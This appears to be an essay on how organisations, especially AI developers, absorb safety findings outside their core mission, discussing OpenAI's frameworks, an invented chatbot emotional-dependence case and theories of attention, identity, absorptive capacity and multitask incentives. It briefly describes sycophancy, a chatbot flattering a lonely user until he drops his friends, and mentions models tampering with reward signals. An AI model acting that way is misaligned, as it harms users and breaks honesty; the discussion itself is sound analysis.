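# How organisations absorb safety findings that fall outside their core mission

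## What counts as a harm outside the mission, and what it means to act on a finding

Organisations often learn of harms that their main purpose gives them no reason to look for. A hospital, an army or a software company collects evidence about the work it exists to do. It tends to learn about everything else by accident, through complaints, outside researchers or a curious employee. Only some of these findings change what the organisation does.

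Companies that build AI models are a current example. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests how much each frontier model it plans to release could help someone make a biological weapon. Its standard pre-release tests did not cover users' emotional dependence on its chatbot, ChatGPT, until October 2025, when OpenAI created a dedicated evaluation set for emotional reliance as part of an update. Before then, it had done some research on the question, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) records that it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when GPT-5 came out.

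An organisation's core mission is the purpose, product or skill by which it defines itself and judges its success. A peripheral harm is a harm outside that mission. It can be more serious than a core harm, because "peripheral" describes the organisation's focus and not the harm's severity. Weapons, for example, became a core concern for OpenAI because it included the safe development of powerful AI in its stated mission and then built rules around a few particular dangers. Nothing about a chatbot itself makes weapons core and loneliness peripheral, and if anything its everyday use has more to do with loneliness.

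A safety finding is evidence, from inside or outside, that an organisation's product or conduct causes or could cause harm. A test result counts, and so does a pile of support tickets. Uptake is the degree to which a finding changes what the organisation does. It has five stages:

- someone notices the finding;
- someone gets responsibility for it;
- someone measures the harm;
- the measurement can block a decision;
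- the organisation keeps all of this going over time.

### One finding, five places to stall

In an invented case, an employee who answers support messages at a chatbot company notices that a few dozen people, when closing their accounts, wrote that they had stopped seeing friends since they began talking to the product every evening. The ticket form has codes for billing and bugs, so she has been filing these messages under "other". The finding goes no further if she thinks no more about it, or if her manager reads the messages as proof of how engaging the product is.

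Suppose someone writes a memo about a harm outside the organisation's core mission. The safety team works on weapons and hacking, the product team works on growth, and the lawyers deal with claims that somebody has filed. Each team can correctly reply that the memo is someone else's responsibility.

A researcher who studies emotional reliance on a chatbot has to distinguish lonely people who enjoy its company from those who are giving up on other people. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. It warned that at such low rates, small changes in method can shift the figures considerably. The clinicians who rated the model's answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A manager who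 would rather not act can point to both the uncertain estimates and the disagreement among clinicians.

Measuring a harm does not by itself block a launch. Someone must also have decided beforehand what score would delay the launch, and someone must have the authority to delay it. Even a company that does all this once may not keep doing it, because the researcher may leave the next year, new models may all pass the old test, or a reorganisation may dissolve the team. The stages can also happen out of order. Engineers can patch a model within a week of the memo without measuring anything, and the next model may then lack the patch.

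Organisations can act more easily on a finding about a core harm. In August 2026 OpenAI's internal tests of Astra, then an unreleased model, showed a large advance in hacking ability. The tests took a few days, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, and the company then concluded overnight that it could not rule out the top level on its cyber scale and told the public. It had published the first version of the framework containing that scale in December 2023, so it didn't have to create a scale or decide who was responsible that week. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was holding back a later model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, and required a safety review before any model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

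### Signs that a harm is peripheral

Outsiders cannot see a developer's internal communications, so they have to rely on what it publishes. Four signs suggest that a harm is peripheral: the developer's safety framework sets no threshold for it, no evaluation of it can block a launch, no named person or group is responsible for it, and no regular report covers it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework shows how a company treats harms inside its mission. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs those safeguards while it is still in development. Before each covered release, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's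 leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also commits to publishing results for major releases. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, is similar. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories define risk tiers, state who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk, and report to the EU's AI Office.

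Bias shows some of the signs. OpenAI studies it, but the framework has no threshold for it. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One, at a commercial developer, said that bias gets reasonable consideration but is "not a priority right now". OpenAI has gone further with emotional dependence, making it part of the standard safety tests for future models, though the announcement gave no score that would delay a release.

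Environmental damage and the conditions of data workers, who label training material and screen disturbing content, are harder to fit into such a framework. The framework is organised around what a model can do, and these harms arise in making and running it. Reuel and colleagues found that only about 8% of developers' own release reports addressed labour conditions.

Harm to animals is the extreme case. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. Under that definition, animal suffering could count as severe only through the economic loss involved. Animals are also absent from the seven kinds of social impact that Reuel and colleagues looked for, so an outside review can overlook the same harms that a developer does.

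### A boundary that moves

Developers differ on which harms they treat as outside their mission. Reuel and colleagues scored the detail of environmental reporting on a scale from 0 to 3, and gave Meta an average of 2.75 and Anthropic 0, although the two companies sell broadly similar technology.

The line can also shift in both directions within a single company. In 2025 OpenAI brought in emotional reliance and dropped persuasion. The first, beta version of the framework had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, later listed a related harm, "harmful manipulation", as a systemic risk. This document sets a far lower bar for severe harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage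 from one incident), yet manipulation is the only one of its four risks without tiers. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. So a law can put a harm on a developer's list and still leave two of the four signs in place, the lack of a threshold and the lack of a test that can block a launch.

Regulators also change what counts as a harm. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts of the EU code counted violations of fundamental rights among the systemic risks. The final text names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and manipulation. During the drafting, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other civil-society groups objected in a joint letter that the draft departed from an international scientific report on AI safety, which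 accepts that general-purpose AI poses risks to fundamental rights (CDT, 2025).

OpenAI's own list may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. It was doing so because Astra was nearing the critical threshold for cyber, a core harm.

### Two research communities

The harms that developers track most closely are mostly those studied by the research community called "AI safety", while bias and labour conditions belong to another, "AI ethics". AI ethics formed around problems with systems already in use, such as facial recognition, biased decisions and the lack of any way for people to contest what a computer decided about them. It has had two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, and much of its work circulates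 as preprints and blog posts. It focuses on what more capable systems might do, and its typical subjects are attacks on models, systems that tamper with their own reward signals, and catastrophic risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, suggest that funding and academic background may help explain the split, but did not test either idea.

The study compared 3,555 papers, about half from ethics and half from safety. A language model scored nearly all of them on how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Of these, 95.4% scored low on both counts, and the study labels them "disengaged". Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much argument, 59 tried to join them and 32 attacked the other field's framing. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60%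 of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

The 95.4% figure is less damning than it sounds. A paper on the mathematics of reward functions has no reason to discuss facial recognition, yet the scoring groups it with a paper whose author refuses to engage. The scores are also not very reliable. Agreement between the model and the two researchers was modest at first (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.48 on engagement and 0.38 on combination). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers reviewed the disagreements alongside the model's reasons. They also excluded work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", where one might expect the two fields to meet.

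Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found emotional over-reliance and the abuse of crowdworkers among the subjects of AI ethics, and sycophancy among those of AI safety. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, and it led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. A chatbot that flatters a lonely man until he drops his friends falls under both fields. Technical work engages least with the other field. None of the 91 papers that engaged closely with it dealt with robustness against attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. A company's safety staff will seldom come across what AI ethics has found if they read mainly the safety literature.

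### Neglect or a choice of priorities

A short list of core harms can be reasonable. Tests take money and staff time, and a rule that any bad result on any test blocks a launch would either block every launch or soon stop being enforced. OpenAI gives five criteria for tracking a capability. The capability must have a plausible path to harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, new in the sense that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company says it set the bar high so that the most serious risks get proportionate attention, and the signatories of the EU code accept a similar principle.

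The measurability criterion favours harms that people have already worked on measuring, so a harm can fail it because it has been neglected. The last criterion fits a pandemic but excludes most harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence. The framework partly addresses this with "research categories" for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to developing better measurements for them. When OpenAI revised the list in 2025, it moved nuclear and radiological risks into a research category, but not persuasion.

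A defensible priority differs from neglect because someone examined the harm before setting it aside. An organisation that made a choice can show what it compared, why it decided as it did, who deals with the harm instead and what would reopen the question. OpenAI can show most of this for persuasion, so its decision was deliberate, even if one thinks it wrong. It gave its reason, argued that many of the remedies lie with society at large, and pointed to its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse. It made a general promise to review the list, but named no finding that would bring the category back.

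Environmental reporting looks worse. Reuel and colleagues separate gaps caused by structural difficulty from gaps caused by strategic deprioritisation, and they put environmental reporting in the second group because developers used to do it and then largely stopped. They attribute the lack of reporting on data workers to a shortage of reliable methods. That seems too generous to developers, who need no new methods to state how many people labelled their data, in which countries and for what pay.

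### The findings nobody sees

Studies of how organisations act on safety findings miss cases because there is seldom a public record when an engineer quietly fixes a problem or a manager quietly conceals one. Outsiders can examine only the cases that leaked, that reached a court or that the organisation chose to announce. Missing the fixes makes organisations look more careless than they are, while missing the concealed problems has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which group is larger.

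Published evaluations only partly show what developers have tested. Reuel and colleagues give the same zero to a developer that tested for bias and kept the result to itself as to one that never tested. Their interviews suggest that the difference matters. One interviewee said of bias that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay"; another said that companies stay silent about the environment so as not to look bad. Companies could stay silent for these reasons whether or not they had found anything.

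Some findings disappear before the organisation knows it has them. Signatories of the EU code acknowledge, in a recital to the European Commission's chapter, that information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and that some may be gone by the time the developer hears of the incident. The support tickets in the invented case could be lost this way. If the company deletes messages from closed accounts after thirty days and the employee takes four months to see the pattern, most of her evidence will be gone.

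## What theories of attention, identity and learning predict

In the invented case, a deletion rule written without lonely users in mind would erase the support tickets. Organisation theorists have several explanations for how findings get lost when nobody means to hide them. Some focus on which issues reach decision-makers, some on what members think their organisation is for, and some on what members already know. Money and careers could explain many of the same cases, but these theories give them less weight.

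All these explanations are easy to apply after the event. If a company ignored a finding, we can say its attention was elsewhere, and if it acted, we can say something caught its attention. A theory is useful only if it rules out some outcomes in advance.

### What reaches the meeting

Herbert Simon argued in 1947 that people in organisations can consider only a small part of the facts and options open to them, and that the organisation does much to determine which part. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, turned this into a general account of why firms do what they do. The account starts with the individual manager, who can keep only a few issues in mind at once and acts on those.

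Which issues people attend to depends heavily on the situation. Ocasio supports this with field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least in places with a single piece of litter. They also littered less, rather than more, after watching someone else drop litter in a clean place. Cialdini's explanation was that one piece of litter in a clean place reminds people of the rule against littering.

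A firm creates most of the situations in which its managers make decisions. Ocasio calls these situations channels, and they include meetings, quarterly reports, budget requests, customer surveys and staff evaluations. Small features of a channel affect what people notice. A committee that meets in a factory will probably think of production problems more readily than one that meets in a restaurant. The agenda limits which issues come up and for how long, and who attends determines which knowledge and interests are present.

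The firm's division of labour, its resources, its most influential people and what Ocasio calls the rules of the game determine which channels exist and which issues are treated as important in them. The rules of the game are shared and mostly unspoken assumptions about how the firm succeeds. His example is Microsoft in the 1990s. Bill Gates believed that no company had yet kept its lead through successive shifts in computer technology, and he had watched IBM misjudge the personal computer. When Netscape took an early lead on the internet, the threat matched what Microsoft's managers already feared, and they responded fast.

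Managers also have a stock of ready answers. According to Ocasio, they tend to place more value on answers that use the firm's existing resources. A finding for which the company has no ready remedy therefore starts at a disadvantage, however good the evidence.

In the invented case, executives might see a weekly report that counts tickets by code, with the messages about lost friends counted under "other". If the form had a code for those messages and the people who approve launches saw the counts, the company could make a different decision even if nobody there cared more about its users.

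Ocasio claims that small differences in channels can significantly change what a firm does. One test would be to make a harm a standing item at the meeting that approves launches, while the evidence about the harm and the cost of fixing it stay the same. Uptake should rise, and it should fall again if the item drops off the agenda. The evidence would count against the theory if findings that never entered a regular channel changed decisions as often as findings that did, or if the channels usually appeared after executives had decided to act. A researcher has to know the dates of both the channel and the decision, because a year later a dashboard that managers built to follow up a decision looks just like one that prompted a decision.

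The theory has a circularity problem. Ocasio's definition of attention covers noticing and interpreting an issue, but also the "focusing of time and effort" on it and on possible responses. Spending time and effort on a problem is already a way of acting on it. By that definition, a company that set up a project on emotional dependence attended to the issue and a company that set up no project didn't, so no observation could contradict the claim that attention drives action. Ocasio also defines strategy as a pattern of attention, which means attention can't be the cause of strategy. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph et al., 2024) still describes the theory in those terms.

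Ocasio admitted that his mechanisms were general and abstract. He saw it as an advantage that the model can explain both why firms change and why they stay the same. But that is an advantage only if someone can predict which will happen by examining a firm's channels beforehand.

The best answer to the charge is to measure attention separately from action. In *Attentional Homogeneity in Industries*, Abrahamson and Hambrick (1997) used text-analysis software to study the letters to shareholders in annual reports from 14 industries that differed widely in how much latitude managers have. Where managers had more latitude, companies in the same industry differed more in what they emphasised in their letters. But the study did not relate attention to later decisions, and letters to shareholders reflect what executives want investors to think about. Agendas and minutes would be better evidence,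 though outsiders rarely get to see them.

In *Attention to Attention* (2011), Ocasio divided the concept into attentional perspective, engagement and selection, with selection as the outcome of the process. Researchers can then ask whether sustained engagement with an issue leads managers to select it, which his 1997 definition made hard to ask. To answer that question, they still have to measure engagement independently of selection.

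### Habits from the core business

Prahalad and Bettis (1986), in *The Dominant Logic*, offered a reason why two managers can read the same report and see different problems in it. They were trying to explain why some diversified companies do better than others. A dominant logic is the way top managers think about their business and decide where its resources go. Managers usually acquire it in the company's core business and keep using it elsewhere.

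Managers who do what the core business needs succeed, so they do more of it. Prahalad and Bettis compare this to chess, where strong players rely on remembered positions. By one estimate, a good ordinary player remembers about 1,300 patterns and a master about 50,000. If the rules change, much of that memory loses its value, and the master may not realise it at first. People also judge by whatever comes to mind most easily, which for a top manager is the core business.

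In one of their examples, managers at Texas Instruments ran calculators, digital watches and personal computers by the logic that had worked for semiconductors, and failed. IBM recognised early that personal computers were a different kind of business from mainframes and gave them an independent unit.

Prahalad and Bettis wrote about new businesses, but extending their idea to harms seems natural. Executives who have spent ten years increasing the use of a product will tend to regard a closed account as a lost customer. If they see the messages about lost friends at all, they may respond with a better offer for customers who are cancelling.

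Prahalad and Bettis, drawing on earlier research on how organisations learn, argue that a dominant logic seldom changes without a crisis, and that the first response to the crisis usually follows the old logic and makes the crisis worse. In their account, managers have to unlearn the old approach before they can adopt a new one, which is harder the more successful the organisation has been. The theory therefore predicts that an organisation will first respond to a harm outside its core mission with one of its usual fixes, whether or not it suits the harm. The theory would be weakened if organisations often changed their approach without a crisis, or if their first responses came as readily from outside experts as from their own usual methods.

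It is hard to know a company's dominant logic before seeing what the company does. Grant (1988), in *On 'dominant logic', relatedness and the link between diversity and performance*, argued that researchers can define the concept more precisely by looking at the functions and systems of corporate management. Budget rules and promotion criteria would be obvious places to look, since companies write them down before any particular finding arrives. Bettis and Prahalad (1995), in *The dominant logic*, later described the logic as a filter. Studying it that way also requires knowing what went in, as well as what came out. Prahalad and Bettis called their own discussion of how a logic changes largely speculative.

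Suggested remedies include a top team whose members have different kinds of experience, rehearsals of possible futures and an accepted place for dissent. The first is easy to test. If it works, companies whose executives have varied backgrounds should pick up findings outside their mission sooner than similar companies whose executives all rose through the same product.

### "Who we are"

Theories of organisational identity address cases where a safety finding reaches the right meeting and everyone there agrees that the harm is real, but nobody takes it on. Stuart Albert and David Whetten introduced the concept of organisational identity in a 1985 book chapter. Talking About Organizations' *Stuart Albert*, a short introduction to their work, describes identity as the sum of claims about what is central to the organisation, what distinguishes it from others, and what connects its present to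 its past.

Members use these claims to sort problems, comparing each new finding with what they take the organisation to be. If it matches, ignoring it would feel like failing at their own job. If it doesn't, they look for whoever is responsible, such as a regulator, a charity, a hospital or the user's family. Researchers have used this idea to explain how the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey first dealt with homeless people in its bus terminals. In the invented case, a manager could sincerely say that loneliness is a terrible problem but not one for a software company to solve.

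Members have personal reasons to keep sorting findings by whether they fit the mission. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, note that an organisation's identity can support its members' self-esteem, which gives them a stake in keeping the organisation's conduct consistent with that identity. They treat the mission as the link between identity and action, because it directs members towards some purposes and away from others.

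In *Strategic Cognition and Issue Salience*, Bundy, Shropshire and Buchholtz (2013) use identity to explain which outside concerns a firm answers. They define salience as how far a concern resonates with managers and gets priority from them. A concern has "expressive salience" if managers see it as material to the firm's core values and beliefs. To count as responsive, a firm must give a thoughtful reply and commit itself to further work on the issue, so a press statement alone would not be enough.

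A connection to the firm's values may not be enough to produce a substantive response. Bundy and colleagues distinguish identity from the strategic frame, the mental template managers use to turn the firm's purpose into strategy. A concern can therefore touch the firm's values but have no connection with its plans. Suppose a chatbot company prides itself on truthful answers and on fairness. A finding that its model flatters users conflicts with its claim to truthfulness and also affects answer quality, which the product team already works on. A finding that its data workers earn too little conflicts with its claim to fairness, but no product plan depends on their pay. The company would probably start a project to address the flattery and issue a statement of concern about the pay.

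To test the theory, a researcher could code a company's identity from documents that predate the findings, then compare how quickly harms of similar severity, evidence and cost to fix get an owner. The theory predicts that harms that fit the earlier identity will get one sooner, and it fails if fit makes no difference. The cost matters because a harm that contradicts what a company claims to be will often threaten its sales too, so money could explain the result.

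The dates matter even more because many companies describe their identity in words broad enough to cover almost anything. A developer whose mission is to benefit humanity could cite it as a reason to protect data workers, or as a reason to leave them to the contractors and concentrate on the technology. An observer could then explain either choice by saying that the harm did or did not fit the company's identity. Facebook said that it existed to make the world more open and connected. Grimes and colleagues use the company as an example of drift from a mission, citing agreements that gave phone makers access to users' personal information, but one could almost as easily describe those agreements as taking openness too far.

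Organisations also act against clear identities. JetBlue described its mission as "bringing humanity back to air travel" and then acquired a reputation for mistreating passengers, at an estimated cost of nearly $30 million. Disney, known for family films, released the adult-themed *Trenchcoat* in the early 1980s and drew criticism for it. Grimes and colleagues report both cases, which count against any strong claim that conduct follows from identity.

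They answer by making the mismatch between identity and conduct part of the theory. Organisations face many values, from society, their field and their own members, which pull their actions in different directions. Outsiders then perceive a drift from the mission, and the organisation may respond by changing its conduct or how it describes itself. Facebook's leaders, for example, adopted a new mission statement after the criticism. This account is more realistic than the idea that identity simply produces action, but if conduct can also reshape identity, a match between the two does not show which came first.

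*The Identity Conundrum and an Expanded Framework of Organizational Identity* (2021), which also defends the concept, attributes the shortage of hypothesis-testing studies largely to a lack of clarity about what identity is, and proposes a framework modelled on the identity of individual people. A clearer definition would make after-the-fact explanations harder to justify. But more than three decades after Albert and Whetten's chapter, the field still had too few studies that could refute its claims.

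### What it takes to understand a finding

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that a firm's ability to recognise outside knowledge, take it in and use it depends on how much related knowledge the firm already has. They call this ability "absorptive capacity", and argue that firms gain much of the prior knowledge it requires by doing their own research. Economists had long assumed that anyone could use knowledge for free once it was public.

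An organisation's ability to judge a safety finding depends partly on whether it already has knowledge related to the subject. A company with a thousand machine-learning engineers may be unable to judge a study of attachment in teenagers, because the engineers might not know which journals to read, whether the questionnaire is standard or whether the effect is large. Safety staff who read little of the AI ethics literature have the same difficulty with its findings. The idea also fits the American military planners who left fire out of their estimates of nuclear damage.

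Cohen and Levinthal had put the argument into a formula in 1989:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

- z is the knowledge that the firm gains in total.
- M is its own research.
- ΣMⱼ is the research of all the other firms in the industry added together, with j standing for each of them in turn.
- θ (theta) is the share of that research that others could learn from, between 0 for perfect secrecy and 1 for complete openness.
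- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from universities.
- γ (gamma) is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of the outside knowledge that it can actually take in, also between 0 and 1.

The firm's own research, M, adds directly to its stock of knowledge, z. It also raises γ, the share of outside knowledge the firm can absorb, because people who do research get better at understanding other people's. This share falls when the outside knowledge is harder to learn.

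An example with invented numbers shows how much a company's gain depends on γ. A chatbot company has a small team that studies emotional dependence, and the team's own research is worth M = 10. Other companies' research is worth 160, and half of it is open to outsiders, so θΣMⱼ = 80. Universities add T = 20, which brings the outside knowledge within reach to 100. With the team in place, the company absorbs a fraction γ = 0.4 of this knowledge and gains z = 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 50.

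The company then closes the team. A few people elsewhere in the company still work on the subject a little, so M falls to 2, and without specialists to read the literature γ falls to 0.05. This gives z = 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7. The company has lost 43, of which only 8 is the team's own output. The other 35 is outside research that nobody at the company can use any more. A finance department that counted only the team's own studies would underestimate the loss by a factor of more than five.

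If γ had stayed at 0.4, the company would still have z = 2 + 0.4 × 100 = 42, and would have lost only the 8 through the closure. The theory can be tested because it predicts that after a company closes a team working on a harm, it will act on fewer outside findings about that harm, and that the drop will be larger than the loss of the team's own studies can explain. If the company keeps picking up outside findings at the old rate, γ did not depend on the team. That could happen if the specialists moved into product groups and kept reading, so a researcher would need to know where they went.

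The formula also implies that new research most helps companies that already have people to read it, which is awkward for outsiders who hope to change a company by publishing more. Suppose that the outside knowledge doubles to 200. With its team, the company would gain 10 + 80 = 90, which is 40 more than before. Without the team, it would gain 2 + 10 = 12, only 5 more than before.

This last calculation relies on a weak assumption in the model. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that γ depends on the firm's own research but not on the amount of outside knowledge. Under this formula, a team of three that can absorb 40% of ten papers could also absorb 40% of ten thousand. In practice the team would fall behind, and its company would gain less than 90.

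Leahy and Neary reject the assumption that the harder outside knowledge is, the more a firm's own research helps the firm absorb it. In their more general model, own research helps most when the knowledge is moderately hard, because specialists add nothing to absorption when anyone can use the knowledge or when nobody can. A firm needs no specialist to use a count of complaints, but it probably needs one to use a study that tries to separate people who were already lonely from people whom the product has made lonely.

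Leahy and Neary nevertheless accept the basic idea because they think the evidence for it is strong. They cite supporting studies of industries in thirteen OECD countries, of individual firms and of the pharmaceutical industry. They find Wakelin's study perhaps the most persuasive. It used one set of data to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and another to measure the research that spilled over from others. The innovators' exports responded more to the spillovers than the non-innovators' exports did.

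Statistical results like these may have another explanation. Studies usually find that a firm's own research and its rivals' research have more effect in combination than separately, and researchers take this as a sign of absorptive capacity. *R&D/Returns Causality* raises the puzzle of what a firm that does half of an industry's research could learn from rivals that each do 5%. One possible answer is that some firms are more able than others. They would get more out of research and so do more of it, and their spending would be a sign of their ability rather than its cause. Wakelin's study doesn't rule this out, since the innovators may have been more able from the start.

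The two explanations predict different outcomes when a team closes. If ability belongs to the firm as a whole, γ should hardly change. If it comes from doing the work, γ should fall within a few years, as the people who knew the field leave or lose touch with it. The evidence that Leahy and Neary cite concerns productivity, exports and innovation, so applying it to safety findings is an analogy. Also, z measures what a company knows rather than uptake, since a company can understand a finding without acting on it.

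### Telling the explanations apart

The theories overlap, so it is hard to tell which one explains a particular case. Ocasio's rules of the game include identity, because they embody the firm's sense of its purpose and so affect which issues seem legitimate. The experience behind a dominant logic is also a source of prior knowledge. When a company closes a research team, it loses the people who could read the literature and those who put the subject on the agenda, and the remaining staff may conclude that the company no longer sees the harm as its business. All of the theories predict that uptake would then fall.

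Cases in which only one thing changes are more informative. Suppose a company adds a score for emotional dependence to its launch report but hires nobody. If attention was missing, launch decisions should start to change. If knowledge was missing, executives will not know how to interpret the score. Another company might hire psychologists but give them no route to the launch meeting. It should then recognise more outside findings without changing its launches. A third might rewrite its mission to include users' wellbeing without changing its staff or meetings. If identity matters by itself, someone should now volunteer to take on findings that used to be passed from team to team.

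The stage at which a finding stalled also helps explain why it stalled. A lack of knowledge should stall a finding early, when someone has to notice it or measure the harm. A mismatch with identity should stall it when someone has to take responsibility. Channels can matter at any stage, but especially when a result has to reach the people who could delay a launch. Sometimes a finding stalls even though specialists understood it, executives had it on their agenda and the company had long claimed to care about that harm. None of these theories explains such a case well, and it is reasonable to ask what the company would have had to give up to act on the finding.

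## What theories of incentives and divided goals predict

Suppose a product manager at the chatbot company has read the memo about lost friends and believes it. She knows how to respond, but she and her engineers would need about six weeks to change how the model talks to people who are withdrawing from everyone else. Her bonus depends on how many people use the product each week, and no report would show what the six weeks achieved. Economists would expect her to put the work off, even if she worries about those users.

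### Paying for what a company can measure

In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent. Many early models of how strongly a principal should reward an agent covered only a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks and assumed that the principal can measure some of them better than others. A bonus then makes people work harder and also draws their attention towards the tasks that earn it. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing and concentrate on the basic skills in the tests.

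A simplified version of the model has one employee and two kinds of work. She puts effort e₁ into product work, which the company measures, and e₂ into safety work, which it doesn't. Her effort costs her

½(e₁² + e₂²) + δe₁e₂

The squared terms mean that each extra hour of either kind of work is more tiring than the last. δ (delta) lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much one kind of work makes the other harder. It is positive if both draw on the same limited time and energy. The company pays her b for each unit of product work and nothing for safety work, but she cares about the users, so each unit of safety work is worth v to her.

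She does more of each kind of work until another unit would cost her as much as she gets from it:

b = e₁ + δe₂

v = e₂ + δe₁

Solving these two equations for safety work gives

e₂ = (v − δb)/(1 − δ²)

Let v = 1 and δ = 0.5. If the reward is 1, she does 0.67 units of each kind of work. If the company raises the reward to 1.5, her product work doubles to 1.33 and her safety work halves to 0.33. At a reward of 2, she does 2 units of product work and no safety work. How much she cares about the users, v, stays at 1 throughout.

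At this last reward, her concern would have to rise from 1 to 1.5 to bring safety work back to 0.67. The company could get the same amount of safety work by cutting the reward back to 1. With higher rewards, better evidence may have no visible effect, because she does no safety work until her concern, v, exceeds δb. If the reward is 4, a study that raised her concern from 1 to 1.9 would not change what she does.

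The best reward for product work depends on how much the company values the safety work it can't measure. Suppose the company gains 2 from each unit of product work and B from each unit of safety work. If the employee doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward simplifies to 2 − δB. With δ at 0.5, the company should offer 2 if it gains nothing from safety work, 1.5 if it values a unit of safety work at 1, and 1 if it values safety work as highly as product work. A company that says it cares about a harm nobody measures, but still pays its managers large bonuses for growth, is either mistaken about how they respond to bonuses or doesn't value the safety work very much.

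Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case in which the agent can switch effort freely between tasks and enjoys neither more than the other. The agent then responds to any bonus for the measured task by abandoning the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays only a fixed wage. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. A builder hurrying to earn it would be less careful and courteous, and those qualities are harder to specify in a contract than a completion date.

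### When a bigger bonus does no harm

The result holds only if δ is positive. If δ is zero, safety work equals v whatever the bonus. If δ is negative, each kind of work makes the other easier, and with δ = −0.5, raising the bonus from 1 to 2 increases safety work from 2 to 2.67. Work on flattery may fit the negative case, because an engineer who has learned why a model agrees with everyone can probably improve its answers more easily too.

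In other ways the formula is too optimistic. It assumes that safety work doesn't affect measured use, but people may use a chatbot less if it encourages them to go out and see their friends. If each unit of safety work also reduced measured use by half a unit, the employee in the example would do no safety work even at a reward of 1.

The formula also treats her concern as fixed, but large bonuses for growth could attract people who care less about anything else, or drive out those who care more. Another assumption is that the company can't measure safety work at all. With even a rough measure, the company could pay for safety work too, but people may then try to raise their scores instead of improving safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

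A company can also divide the work between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, it should put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks in another job with weaker rewards. This is an argument for a separate safety team. But they warn that a company can't always separate quality from output, and the product manager's engineers would have the same difficulty separating how the chatbot treats lonely people from how it treats everyone.

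Another option is a rule that restricts what an agent may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such restrictions as a substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. A launch-blocking evaluation works similarly. If no model can be released until it passes, the product manager has to do the safety work to get her product bonus, and a larger bonus gives her more reason to finish it. The company still needs a test good enough that passing it is evidence of safety.

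The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is about pay and sales. In the electronic components industry, how hard it was to measure each salesperson's results best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales before costs, while managers of near-identical restaurants owned by the chain usually had no bonus. Both patterns fit the model, but neither shows directly that people do less unmeasured work when the bonus for measured work rises. Testing this for safety work would require comparing teams before and after a change in their bonuses.

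### Agencies with too many duties

Public agencies face a similar problem even without bonuses. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) treats Congress as the principal and American federal agencies as its agents, which it rewards and punishes through budgets, powers and unpleasant hearings. Each agency has a main job, plus duties that Congress has imposed on all agencies, such as protecting the environment and releasing information to the public. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson called these secondary duties "contextual goals".

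Biber predicts that agencies will do worst on duties that are hard to measure and that conflict with something easier to measure. This can happen simply because Congress is unsure what agencies are doing and judges them by the results it can see, even if they work hard, agree with Congress and don't serve an industry. One of Wilson's examples is the FBI, which long put bank robberies and kidnappings ahead of drugs and organised crime. Robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and drug work carried a risk of corruption.

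Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. An 1897 law required the managers of the national forests to protect timber and water. Congress added recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish in 1960, and the diversity of plant and animal species in 1976. Timber production nevertheless kept growing through the late 1970s and the 1980s, often causing substantial environmental damage. In the Pacific Northwest, biologists began warning in the 1970s that logging old forests threatened the spotted owl, but the Service was slow to collect information about the bird.

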